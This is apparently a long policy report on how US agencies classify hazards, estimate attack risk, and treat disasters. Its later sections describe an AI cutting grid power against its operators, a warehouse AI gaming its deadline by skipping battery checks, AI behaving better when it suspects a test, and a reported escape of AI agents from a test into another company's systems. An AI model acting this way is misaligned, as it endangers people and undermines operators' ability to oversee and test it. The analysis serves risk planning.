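Agencies that use the three groups, including FEMA, don't always put the same hazards in each. The glossary for one of FEMA's online courses has only two groups, natural hazards and "adversarial/human-caused hazards". The second group includes both technological hazards and intentional acts. Its examples are terrorist attacks, riots, hazardous materials releases and major computer failures, such as the loss of a 911 emergency call system.

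This may be careless editing. The glossary also describes FEMA as an independent agency, which it hasn't been since 2003, so someone probably assembled it from older material. Still, a student who learned the groups from this glossary would call a broken telephone exchange "adversarial", although it counts as technological under the guide.

FEMA's treatment of cyber security has also changed. The toolkit that came with FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Guide* (2012) lists reading for each kind of hazard. The documents under "Human-Caused Incidents" are about terrorism and violent extremism. Both documents under "Technological Incidents" are about cyber security. One describes the skills that security staff need, and the other outlines the government's national cyber security programme. Yet the SNRA had classed cyber attacks as adversarial only months earlier, and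 later editions of FEMA's guide do the same.

The toolkit's classification may be based on the computers, and the SNRA's on the people who attack them. Both are understandable, but only the SNRA's follows FEMA's definition.

Georgia groups some hazards differently from FEMA. *Hazard Identification and Grouping*, a list from the state's emergency management agency (GEMA), classes releases of hazardous materials as human-caused, including leaks from storage and spills in transit. It also classes radiological releases as human-caused, and divides them into "technical" and "hostile" ones. Under FEMA's definitions, a technical release would be a technological hazard, and only a hostile one would be human-caused.

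Georgia's technological group contains only dam failure and infrastructure failure. The grouping doesn't seem to follow a single rule. If Georgia counts an accidental chemical spill as human-caused because people make, store and move chemicals, then dam failure should count as human-caused too, because people design and maintain dams. GEMA also lists food-borne disease as a natural hazard, while the SNRA treats unintentional food contamination as an accident.

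These differences do little harm within a single state's THIRA. Georgia needs the same number of decontamination teams for a chlorine leak however the leak is classified. The differences cause problems when someone compares states or combines their results. A count of "human-caused" hazards would include tanker leaks in Georgia but only deliberate attacks in a state that followed FEMA's guide.

GEMA's list has no entry for AI, and it isn't obvious where one would go. If an AI system running part of the grid cut off the power against its operators' wishes, Georgia could record the event as an energy failure, which is technological, or as a cyber security incident, which is human-caused and includes infrastructure disruptions. Both headings describe what happened to the power supply, regardless of what the system was trying to do.

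Public plans show only part of what states are preparing for. THIRA and preparedness review data are "for official use only", so FEMA can't distribute them outside the federal government, although a state may publish its own. Hazard mitigation plans are a poor substitute because their risk assessments only have to cover natural hazards. Barnosky and colleagues found that some communities include other kinds, but a county worried about AI could have no reason to mention it in its plan.

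### THIRA and federal grants in 2026

DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Emergency Management Performance Grant Program* (2026) offers the 56 states and territories about $337 million for planning, training, exercises and staff salaries. As a condition of the grant, recipients must still complete both the THIRA and the preparedness review, and use them as the main basis for their spending priorities. FEMA wants at least 60% of projects that build new capabilities to address gaps identified in the assessments.

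DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), which covers a larger programme worth $1.064 billion, also requires investments to align with the THIRA and the review.

The work takes a lot of time. FEMA estimates that respondents will spend 88,779 hours a year on it, according to PRIA's *FEMA Surveys States on Disaster Prep* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks government policy. That averages about 347 hours each. The true figure may be higher, because Barnosky and colleagues judged that FEMA's method of measuring the burden was probably flawed. States in their sample spent an average of more than 2,000 hours a year on the THIRA process and mitigation planning combined.

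It is less clear whether the results are worth the effort. Barnosky and colleagues heard from 259 people in interviews and group sessions, and state and local officials often said they used the THIRA only to secure grants, although survey respondents had reported using it broadly in planning and exercises. FEMA staff said that many communities submit solid data, but that a significant proportion guess at their figures or even manipulate them. Barnosky and colleagues also found little agreement between the gaps reported by states and those reported by their own high-risk cities.

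If officials do the assessment mainly to qualify for a grant, they have little reason to spend time on a hazard that the grant doesn't mention. The smaller programme's priorities for 2026 are extreme weather and general readiness. The larger programme's five priorities are crowded places, information-sharing centres and task forces, cyber security, elections and the border. An AI system acting against its operators might qualify under cyber security, but none of these priorities would prompt a planner to think of it.

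Intent also matters again in the larger programme. Most of its money goes to states and high-risk urban areas, and DHS requires every project under those two parts to be clearly connected to preventing, preparing for, protecting against or responding to terrorism. In the imaginary outage, the region needed 1,500 more shelter beds whether the cause was old equipment or hackers. To buy them with this money, its officials would have to show how the beds would help after a terrorist attack.

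## What separates an accident from an attack

THIRA's forensics target, the terrorism rule in the larger grant programme and the SNRA's adversarial group all depend on whether somebody meant to cause harm. The closest thing to an official test is DHS's 2010 lexicon, which defines 123 terms. It isn't law, and DHS warned that statutes and regulations may define the same words differently.

### The DHS definitions

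| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty" |
| Natural hazard | Harm or difficulty that comes from "a meteorological, environmental, or geological phenomenon", or from several at once |
| Accidental hazard | A source of harm or difficulty "created by negligence, error, or unintended failure" |
| Intentional hazard | Harm, duress or difficulty that comes from "a deliberate action or a planned course of action" |
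| Threat | A "natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity, or action" that could harm life, information, operations, the environment or property |
| Adversary | An "individual, group, organization, or government" that conducts "detrimental activities" or intends to |
| Intent | "A state of mind or desire to achieve an objective" |

The lexicon has no entry for "technological hazard". The nearest equivalent, "accidental hazard", is broader. A cook who leaves chicken out overnight creates an accidental hazard, although no technology has failed. In a note on strategic risk, DHS divides the external dangers an organisation faces into adversaries, natural hazards and "non-adversarial human actions, such as accidents". On that reading, the accident group covers things people do without hostility, whether or not a machine is involved. This would help explain why the group included a surge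 of migrants in 2015.

The DHS definition of "adversary" includes organisations, so a company could be one, but an animal, a germ or a machine could not. Read literally, the definition doesn't require intent, because it covers anyone who conducts detrimental activities *or* intends to. A company that accidentally polluted a river would qualify. DHS probably didn't mean that, since its example of an adversary is al-Qaeda.

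According to a note in the same entry, an adversary may intend to do harm without being able to, while a threat has both the intent and the capability. This narrower sense of "threat" conflicts with the department's own definition, which also covers hurricanes.

The lexicon's definition of "intentional hazard" has a different problem, which is that it requires a deliberate action but not a wish to do harm. Suppose the operators of an overfull reservoir open the gates to save the dam, knowing the water will flood six empty houses. They are acting deliberately and according to a plan, so the release counts as an intentional hazard, though hardly anyone would call it an attack. FEMA's planning guide is better on this point because it limits the human-caused group to an adversary's intentional actions.

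So an attack requires a deliberate act by someone who is trying to do harm, or at least using harm to get something else, as a gang does when it cuts off a city's power for ransom. The lexicon defines intent as a state of mind or desire. That definition fits a person well and a company less well, and whether it could fit an AI system is debatable.

### Two questions behind three groups

The three groups sort hazards both by whether the harm comes from nature or from something people made, and by whether anybody intended it.

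| | Nobody meant the harm | Somebody meant the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm comes from nature** | Hurricane; earthquake; seasonal influenza | Anthrax in the post; deliberate spread of foot-and-mouth disease; an arsonist's wildfire |
| **The harm comes from a made thing** | Collapse of an old dam; chlorine leak from a corroded valve | Bombing; hacking of a dam's gates; sabotage of a chlorine tank |

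The left-hand column lists natural hazards at the top and technological hazards below. The right-hand column lists only human-caused hazards. In effect, planners first ask whether anyone intended the harm, and ask what caused it only if no one did.

Grouping attacks together hides some useful information about them. Anthrax is caused by a bacterium that lives naturally in soil and infects livestock. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing its spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, and five people died. The SNRA would put such an attack in the same group as a bombing, and the two have a lot in common for detectives. But a doctor treating the victims needs to know about anthrax, and would learn more from the case of a farmer infected by a cow than from the case of a bomb victim. The SNRA's paired entries for food, chemicals and radiation partly make up for this by listing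 similar harms in both columns.

The question about nature is also ambiguous, because it can refer to what does the damage or to what set it off. When a camper drops a cigarette and starts a wildfire, a fire spreading through dry forest does the damage, but a careless person set it off. DHS defined natural hazards by the kind of phenomenon and accidental hazards by the kind of human failing, so one event can satisfy both definitions.

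### Cases near the line

An arsonist who sets a hillside alight to destroy the houses on it is an adversary, and the fire is an intentional hazard because the arsonist meant to cause the harm. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day also lights a fire deliberately, but he wants to clear a field, so it's an accident if the flames reach the same houses.

Fires started by power lines are harder to classify. In November 2018 a worn hook on a Pacific Gas and Electric transmission line broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in northern California. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Under the lexicon this looks like an accidental hazard, because equipment failed and the company had neglected it. Under the SNRA it would count as natural, like any other wildfire that did more than $100 million of damage. The answer depends on whether the label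 describes the ignition, which is more useful to a utility inspector, or the fire that followed, which is more useful to a fire chief facing dry brush and high winds.

An earthquake that breaks a chlorine tank raises a similar problem, but the two events are easier to separate. Engineers Canada's *Public guideline on risk management* lists natural hazards that trigger technological disasters among the typical elements of an accident scenario, along with "domino events", in which one accident, such as a fire, sets off others and the damage escalates. To plan for domino events, engineers need to know how the first accident could spread, for example through heat or a pressure wave, and how likely each further step is.

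A fault tree is a diagram that can lay out such a chain, starting with the final outcome and working back to its possible causes. The chlorine release requires both a strong earthquake and a tank too weak to withstand it. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a strong earthquake each year and a 50% chance that one would break the tank. The chance of a release is then 1% a year. If the owner bolts the tank down and cuts the chance of it breaking to 5%, the chance of a release falls to 0.1% a year.

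Nobody can prevent the earthquake, so any improvement must come from the technological side. A planner who classified the release as natural because an earthquake started it could easily overlook the bolts. It makes more sense to label the earthquake natural and the release accidental.

Gross negligence can be hard to classify as an accident or an attack. Suppose a plant manager disconnects a leak alarm because false alarms keep stopping production, and eight months later chlorine escapes and kills four people. The leak is an accident caused by negligence, even if a court sends the manager to prison. He disconnected the alarm deliberately, which can make the leak seem intentional, but he isn't an adversary, because he didn't want a leak and would have stopped it if he could.

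The Model Penal Code, a 1962 criminal law text that has influenced the laws of many US states, distinguishes people who act purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The hazard groups cover all four with only "accident" and "attack". Purposeful acts clearly belong with attacks, and reckless and negligent ones can go with accidents.

Harm that someone foresees but doesn't want is harder to classify. Suppose a factory owner dumps solvent in a river to save money, knowing that it will reach a town's wells and make people ill, though he doesn't want that to happen. He meets the lexicon's definition of an adversary because he conducts a detrimental activity, but "attack" seems the wrong word for what he did, and the DHS definitions don't settle whether it was one.

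Sabotage by an employee is simpler to classify in principle. DHS lists insider threats among the dangers that people cause intentionally, so if an angry worker opens the chlorine valve to hurt his employer, the leak is an attack, even though he has a key. Proving sabotage is difficult because an employee may know the plant well enough to make the leak look like the result of a worn valve.

The dispute over the Bhopal leak shows how long it can take to tell an accident from an attack. Both accounts involve water entering the same tank, but Union Carbide has maintained that a disgruntled worker let it in deliberately. In 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, an Indian court instead convicted seven former officials of the company's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

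A pandemic of disputed origin could belong to any of the three groups. If the virus that causes Covid-19 passed from animals to people at a market, the pandemic was a natural hazard. If the virus escaped from a laboratory by mistake, the pandemic was an accidental hazard, even if the virus came from nature. A deliberate release would have made it an attack. US intelligence agencies have disagreed about the first two explanations, but they judged in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

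Only evidence about the earliest infections could settle the pandemic's origin, and that evidence may never turn up. The origin matters to anyone trying to prevent the next pandemic, because they have to decide how much effort to put into animal markets and how much into laboratories.

### The argument that no disaster is natural

Some disaster researchers think the term "natural disaster" is a mistake even when people did nothing to trigger the event, because an earthquake in an empty desert isn't a disaster. "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters" (*Nature*, 1976), by Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner, argued that disasters were becoming more frequent, although there was no sign that the underlying physical events were. The likelier explanation, it argued, was that more people were living in conditions that left them vulnerable.

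Two imaginary towns of 10,000 people, hit by the same earthquake, illustrate their argument. In the first town, 500 people live in unreinforced brick houses, compared with 6,000 in the second. If the earthquake kills one in 50 of the people in brick houses and nobody else, 10 people die in the first town and 120 in the second. Because the shaking was the same, the difference of 110 deaths comes from the buildings. Calling all 120 deaths "natural" makes it easier to forget who approved those houses and who couldn't afford to live elsewhere.

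This is right about disasters, but it doesn't show that "natural hazard" is a useless label. DHS treats vulnerability as a separate part of risk and defines it to include the design, location and operation of whatever might be harmed. A planner can therefore call the earthquake a natural hazard and the brick houses a vulnerability, and still agree with O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner about what killed people in the second town.

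Labeling the trigger is still useful. A planner who knows that the hazard is an earthquake can ask geologists how often to expect one, and knows that no inspection or arrest will prevent it. The argument also applies outside the natural group, since a bomb kills more people in a weak building than in a strong one, but investigators still need to know that it was a bomb.

### How well the groups work as categories

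How hazards are sorted can change which risks look serious. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that defining the categories involves value choices.

The way analysts group hazards can change which one ranks first, even when the risks stay the same. Suppose that attacks cost a country $2 billion a year and industrial accidents cost $1.5 billion. If analysts divide attacks into ten equal categories of $200 million and leave accidents as one, accidents rank first. Attacks rank first if analysts divide up the accidents instead.

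Hazards can be grouped in many ways. Harm from a coal-fired power station could be listed under power stations, sulphur oxides, outdoor air or lung disease. Homeland security analysts could sort hazards by place or by industry, and sorting by industry would put a storm, a worn-out substation and a hacker together under "electricity". Morgan and colleagues suggest that most organisations start with initiating events or with the pollutants released, then adjust the categories for other considerations. The three hazard groups fit the first part of this advice because they are based on initiating events.

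Morgan and colleagues also conclude that categories should match the organisations that manage the risks. The three groups meet this criterion better than the others. Forecasters and geologists watch for natural hazards, engineers and safety inspectors try to prevent accidents, and police and intelligence officers try to prevent attacks. Each can find most of their work in one part of the list.

The groups do less well by some other standards. *A taxonomy of cyber risk taxonomies* proposes that a good classification should be complete, have categories that don't overlap, be easy to understand without further context, and let users divide each category further as they learn more. The three groups are easy to divide further, as the SNRA's growth from 23 events to 38 shows. They are harder to understand without context, because the "human-caused" group leaves out most of the harm that people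 cause.

It is less clear whether the hazard groups are complete. Every event either was or wasn't intentional, so in principle the groups leave nothing out, but officials often don't know which it was. Doctors and coroners in the United States face the same problem when they record how someone died. Besides natural death, accident, suicide and homicide, the standard death certificate has boxes for a pending investigation and for cases where nobody could determine the answer. Adding an undetermined category to the hazard groups would better reflect what officials know.

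Overlap is the worst problem, mainly between natural hazards and accidents. *Hazards Impacts and Risk in Urban Climate Resilience Planning*, a 2025 working draft on classifying hazards, offers a partial solution. It requires classes to be unambiguous and mutually exclusive, but allows a narrow class to belong to more than one broader class. For example, "wildfires from power lines" could appear under both wildfires and infrastructure failures. Planners could find the entry under either heading, but anyone adding up losses would have to avoid counting it twice.

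The Government of Canada's *Guide to Risk Taxonomies* recommends categories that are comprehensive, common to the whole organisation and stable over time, so that officials can combine results from different offices and compare one year with another. Georgia's categories differ from FEMA's, so the categories aren't fully common across the US. They haven't been very stable either, as FEMA's treatment of cyber security shows.

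DHS itself has used a different set. In 2016 it asked RAND to design a new way of comparing national risks, and Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018), in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, listed 28 threats and hazards in seven groups:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 8 |
| Terrorist threats | 7 |
| Illegal activities | 5 |
| Cyber threats | 3 |
| Health hazards | 3 |
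| Infrastructure hazards | 1 |
| Other | 1 |

This solves some of the SNRA's problems. Diseases have their own group, so nobody has to decide whether an outbreak is a natural hazard or an accident. Mass migration is listed with illegal activities instead of accidents. Willis and colleagues accepted persistent problems as well as distinct events, so they could include drug trafficking.

But the list has a single entry for every technical failure or industrial accident in critical infrastructure that results from "human error or age". A dam collapse, a chlorine leak and a reactor meltdown would all fall under it, while terrorists have seven entries and hackers three. By the reasoning of Morgan and colleagues, this uneven grouping could easily affect how people rank the risks.

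Electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area, had no obvious place among the seven groups. It is the only hazard in the "other" group, but RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a set of slides about the same project, lists it among the terrorist threats.

### Whether intent makes a risk worse

Sorting by intent also involves a moral judgement. *A Scale of Risk* (Gardoni and Murphy, 2013) proposes comparing risks by their source as well as their probability and consequences, so two risks with the same expected number of deaths may not be equally grave. Many people would probably say that a murder is worse than a fatal accident, but it's less obvious that a government should spend more to prevent the murder.

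People seem to worry more about attacks when they judge quickly. RAND compared two ways of asking the public to rank ten hazards. In a 2013 survey, 528 people read a short summary of each hazard and a table of data. In a series of workshops lasting five to six hours, 26 people studied the risks in more detail and discussed them. The table gives the average rank of four of the hazards, where 1 is the most worrying.

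| Hazard | Survey | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bombing | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Cyber attack | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Hurricane | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Earthquake | 6.0 | 3.4 |

Workshop participants were much less worried about attacks and more worried about natural disasters, and their rankings followed average deaths per year far more closely. Some of the difference could come from who took part, because the groups were small and not representative. Still, it suggests that part of the extra concern about attacks fades when people have time and information. This is a reason to be cautious about building intent into the categories, since officials might then give attacks more weight without deciding that they should.

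The RAND researchers grouped the hazards for convenience, but also recorded whether each was natural or human-induced as one of 17 attributes, alongside deaths, economic damage and the quality of the scientific evidence. Participants could then decide for themselves how much that distinction mattered.

Emergency planners could similarly record the source of a harm and the intent behind it separately. Officials could first list a chlorine leak as "human-made, intent unknown", then add the intent once investigators established it, without moving the leak to a different category. Planners could also record other things, such as whether the hazard changes its behaviour when people defend against it.

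## Estimating the risk of a hazard that reacts to defences

Whether a hazard reacts to defences matters most when officials decide how to spend money, because they need to estimate how much harm a new wall, alarm or guard would prevent. The method normally used for accidents can be badly wrong for attacks.

### How engineers estimate accident risk

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count past failures. If a water company has run 500 pumps for ten years and recorded 25 breakdowns, each pump fails about once in 200 years. The company can expect two or three breakdowns a year, as long as it keeps the same pumps and maintains them the same way.

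Big accidents are usually too rare to count, so engineers use a fault tree to break them down into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. Suppose a dam floods the valley only if its gate sticks during high water, and the gate sticks only if both the main motor and the backup fail. If the main motor fails one time in 100 and the backup independently fails one time in 50, both fail one time in 5,000. The operators need the gate ten times a year, so it will stick about once in 500 years. If a flood costs $200 million, the expected loss is $400,000 a year.

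This calculation assumes that the two motors fail independently. If both draw power from the same cable, one fallen tree could stop them together, and the real risk could be far higher.

For dam failures, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* combined historical data with modelling by the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs many dams in the western states. Even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, according to *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) by the National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science.

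An average frequency can also hide how risk changes over time. Cox (2009), in *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk*, questions the textbook idea that risk is frequency times consequence. For instance, two kinds of valve might both fail once in ten years on average, one at random and the other by wearing out at about that age. The kind that wears out is safe for its first years and dangerous when old, but the average doesn't show this.

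Despite these problems, engineers can usually predict whether a repair will help. A motor's failure rate doesn't rise because someone has installed a backup, so engineers can add a third motor to the fault tree and calculate its benefit before buying it.

### The formula for attacks

Analysts often calculate the risk of terrorism with three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defines threat as the probability of an attack, vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence as the losses if it does succeed. If a building has a 10% chance of being attacked this year, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cause $10 million in losses, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500,000 a year.

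The formula, which the National Research Council traces to nineteenth-century forecasts for the Thames, works well for floods. For a river, the threat is how often high water comes, the vulnerability is the chance that the levees fail to hold it, and the consequence is the damage behind them. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, some levees collapsed at water levels they should have withstood, because the soil beneath them was weaker than engineers had expected. The weak soil made the city more vulnerable without changing the threat from hurricanes.

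When estimating the risk of an attack, analysts can't safely estimate each factor on its own, because a change in vulnerability can change the threat. For example, a site with weak soil could attract a bomber who knew about the soil.

Threat is also the hardest factor to estimate. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking experts for comparisons, such as whether a dirty bomb is more likely than a home-made nuclear weapon, because these are easier to judge than absolute probabilities. FEMA instead cut the weight given to threat in some of its grant programmes from 0.20 to 0.10, so that its priorities depended less on assumptions about attackers.

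The SNRA's analysts counted only successful attacks, so they didn't separate threat from vulnerability. A single figure for successful attacks can't show how much improving a defence would help.

### Two sites and one opponent

Suppose there is one attempt a year to damage one of two sites. An attempt has a 0.5 chance of success at site A and a 0.4 chance at site B, and a success at either costs $10 million. Officials can spend their defence budget on site A alone, cutting the chance there to 0.1, or spend the same money on both sites, cutting the chance at each to 0.25.

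The table gives the expected loss per year in millions of dollars.

| | No defence | Defend A only | Defend both partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures always strike A | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| An opponent chooses the site | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |

If the "attempts" are equipment failures that always happen at site A, defending it cuts the expected loss from $5 million to $1 million a year. An opponent who wants to succeed will see the new defence and move to site B, where the chance of success is still 0.4. The expected loss then falls only to $4 million, so the officials save $1 million a year instead of the $4 million they expected.

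The best choice also depends on the hazard, since defending site A is better against equipment failures but dividing the money is better against an opponent. Officials who relied on last year's records would choose wrongly against an opponent, because before the defence went in, an opponent would have struck site A every time, just as a faulty machine would.

The formula still works if the threat figures are updated along with the vulnerability. After the opponent moves, the threat is 0 at site A and 1 at site B, so the risk is 1 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million. The SNRA would be a poor guide to choosing between these defences because it didn't model how attackers change tactics.

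### The dispute over probabilities

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that methods based on the formula may not direct money to where it would reduce risk most. One reason is that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors, so it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose two warehouses hold equally valuable goods. A burglar has a 0.6 chance of success at the first on any night. The second has a guard every other night, so the chance there alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 and averages 0.5. An analyst who used the averages would rank the first warehouse as more vulnerable. But a burglar who watches the second for a week will come on a night without a guard, when the chance of success is 0.9.

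The most prominent target of this kind of criticism was DHS's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that someone would release them on purpose. Experts estimated the probability of each step of an attack, such as choosing a target and obtaining a germ, much as an engineer would estimate the probability that a motor fails. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised DHS not to base decisions on it until the department had corrected its flaws. The committee found mathematical errors and needless complexity, and it also objected to the basic approach, arguing that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

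In the two-site example, analysts should therefore work out what the opponent wants and can do, then calculate which site he will attack, rather than ask an expert how likely an attack on site B is.

Five members of the committee defended its findings in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts using the DHS method before 11 September 2001 would have assigned small probabilities to the World Trade Center being a target and to planes being the weapon. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

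This argument is weaker than it seems, because small probabilities for particular plots don't make the total risk small. If terrorists could choose among ten targets and ten weapons, and all 100 combinations were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1%, but together they would add up to 100%. The better objection is that terrorists don't pick combinations at random, so the risk is concentrated in the ones that suit them.

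Ezell and colleagues replied that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, whether it concerns a terrorist or a machine. Analysts can start with a baseline that assumes current defences, then reassess the probabilities when the defences change. They also doubted that attackers respond as predictably as the committee's approach implied, since officials often can't tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, let alone changed their plans because of it.

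Officials can express that doubt as a probability. If they think there is a 70% chance that the opponent will notice the defence at site A and move, the expected loss is 0.7 × $4 million + 0.3 × $1 million, or $3.1 million. Defending site A alone is the better choice only if that chance is below 50%. An expert who can't give an exact figure may still be able to say whether it is above or below 50%.

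Ezell and colleagues also argued that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department staff took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

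Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that reassessment isn't enough. If attackers learn how the defender has ranked five possible attacks by likelihood, they could choose the third, avoiding the top two, which the defender is probably ready for, and the bottom two, which may be too hard. The estimates would then be self-defeating, because the attacks ranked most likely would not happen.

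Keeping the rankings secret wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers may know things the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox illustrated this with invented records of two types of attack.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

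Attack B is easier for both kinds of attacker, but attack A seems about four times as likely to succeed overall, only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who has only the bottom row will therefore protect against attack A. If the new defence pushes everyone towards attack B, each kind of attacker will succeed roughly twice as often.

Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the critics' own methods would work at full scale. The critics replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice.

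The National Research Council's 2010 review fell between the two sides, but closer to the critics. The committee considered the three factors a good way to organise information, but found their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It also concluded that none of DHS's risk methods, except those for natural disasters, was yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid.

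Both sides agree that a new defence can change the probability of an attack, but they disagree about whether an expert can judge the change or a model has to calculate it. Expert judgement may be good enough for ranking dangers under present defences. The critics have the better case for using a model to choose a new defence, because that decision depends on what the attacker does afterwards.

### What game theory adds

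Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a simple game-theoretic model, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss. One of the models the 2008 committee proposed adds a stage in which the defender responds to the attack with whatever the earlier spending paid for.

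The advantage of such a model is that it calculates the attacker's move to site B, so nobody has to guess it. It can also account for deterrence, which has no equivalent for mechanical failures such as a worn gate. If the attacker gives up whenever his chance of success is below 0.3, dividing the money between the sites cuts the expected loss to zero.

This method requires the analyst to make assumptions about the opponent. The two-site example assumes that the opponent knows his chance of success at each site, can reach both and values them equally. If he hates the owners of site A and values a success there more than four times as much as one at site B, he will stay at A, and the loss really will fall to $1 million. If the officials forgot a site C where his chance of success is 0.45, he will go there and the loss will be $4.5 million.

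To deal with such doubts, Brown and Cox propose considering a range of possible attackers and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. For the two listed sites, that means dividing the money, since the loss is then $2.5 million whichever site is attacked. They would also put more effort into helping power grids and other systems keep working after damage, which doesn't require guessing the cause.

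### AI systems that try other routes

A goal-directed AI system can put its operator in the same position as the officials defending site A. Suppose a warehouse company tells an AI system to get every order out by midnight. The system can save time unsafely by running the forklifts too fast or skipping their battery checks. Speeding causes most accidents, so the company fits speed limiters.

If the speeding came from a software fault, the limiters would prevent most of the accidents. But the system still has to meet the midnight deadline, so it makes up the lost time by skipping more battery checks, and battery fires increase as collisions fall.

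This can happen even if the system doesn't want anyone hurt and doesn't meet DHS's definition of an adversary. The calculation in the two-site example didn't include the opponent's motives. He moved because he compared his options and took the one most likely to work, and a system that selects actions to meet a deadline can do the same.

The warehouse company has some advantages over counterterrorism officials. It can change the system's objective, for instance by counting an order as late if anyone skipped a battery check. It can also run copies of the system thousands of times to see which shortcuts they take, which officials can't do with a terrorist group. Such tests are usually safe, although in July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a test and broke into another company's systems.

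Even so, the company may not think of every shortcut, and a more capable system may find ones that an older system missed. Brown and Cox's defender made the mistake of grouping strong and weak attackers together. An operator could make the same mistake by relying on incident records that come mostly from older, weaker AI systems.

### Test results from a system that suspects a test

Testing helps only if a system behaves in tests as it will in use. That is a reasonable assumption for a pump, but not for every machine. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained software that could make them run cleaner in official emissions tests than on the road. Repeating the same laboratory test on more of these cars would not have revealed the difference.

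If an AI system behaves better when it suspects a test, its behaviour in tests could differ from its behaviour in use without anyone planning it. Here, a system "suspects" a test if it produces text saying that it may be in one.

An example with invented figures shows why this could matter. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't. It suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 10% of runs in ordinary use.

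| | Runs with suspicion | Runs without suspicion | Overall misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| In tests | 90% | 10% | 1.9% |
| In use | 10% | 90% | 9.1% |

The tests would understate the problem almost fivefold. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would give the developer a more precise figure of 1.9% but would not correct the understatement.

An AI system can mention that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Tests could even overstate misbehaviour, if a system takes less care when it treats a situation as fictional. A low rate of misbehaviour in tests may therefore be accurate, but if the system often suspects a test, the rate is a less reliable forecast than the same figure would be for a pump.

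Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work and by checking behaviour in actual use. But records from use reveal a dangerous failure only after it has happened.

### AI failures that repeat

Many AI failures, like wear in a pump, do not react to defences. Suppose a hospital's transcription software drops the word "not" from one sentence in 10,000. If the hospital dictates two million sentences a year, the software makes 200 such errors, and if one in 100 leads to the wrong treatment, two patients a year are harmed. An update that cuts the error rate to one in 100,000 would reduce this to one patient every five years. The hospital has no reason to expect the software to get around the update by making a different error.

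Failure records may be more useful for this kind of software than for dams, because engineers can replay the same recordings after every update and count the errors, but they can't replay a dam failure. An update can introduce new faults, which makes the old records less useful, but this also happens when a company buys a new model of pump.

Treating every AI fault as the work of an opponent would also waste money. In the two-site example, officials who split their money between the sites to guard against an opponent would lose $2.5 million a year if the failures always struck site A, though they could have cut the loss to $1 million.

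An operator can get some idea of which method to use by checking what happens after a fix. If total harm falls by about as much as the failure records predicted, the records are probably a good guide. If one kind of harm falls and another rises, as with the collisions and battery fires, the operator should look for an objective that still rewards the unsafe behaviour. There may not be one, because harm can also shift for purely physical reasons. A higher levee on one bank of a river can send floodwater over the other, but engineers can calculate where that water will go.

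## What the label changes in disaster aid, leadership and federal policy

A disaster's label can affect how much federal money a state receives and which agency takes charge. The main law on federal disaster aid is the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act (the Stafford Act). A governor normally asks for a declaration under the Act, and only the president can grant one.

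### Emergencies and major disasters

The president can declare either an emergency or a major disaster. An emergency declaration mostly pays for urgent work such as rescue, shelter and generators, up to $5 million, which the president can exceed if more help is needed. A major disaster declaration can also pay to rebuild roads and public buildings, support people who have lost their jobs and reduce the damage from the next disaster, so it is usually worth far more to a state.

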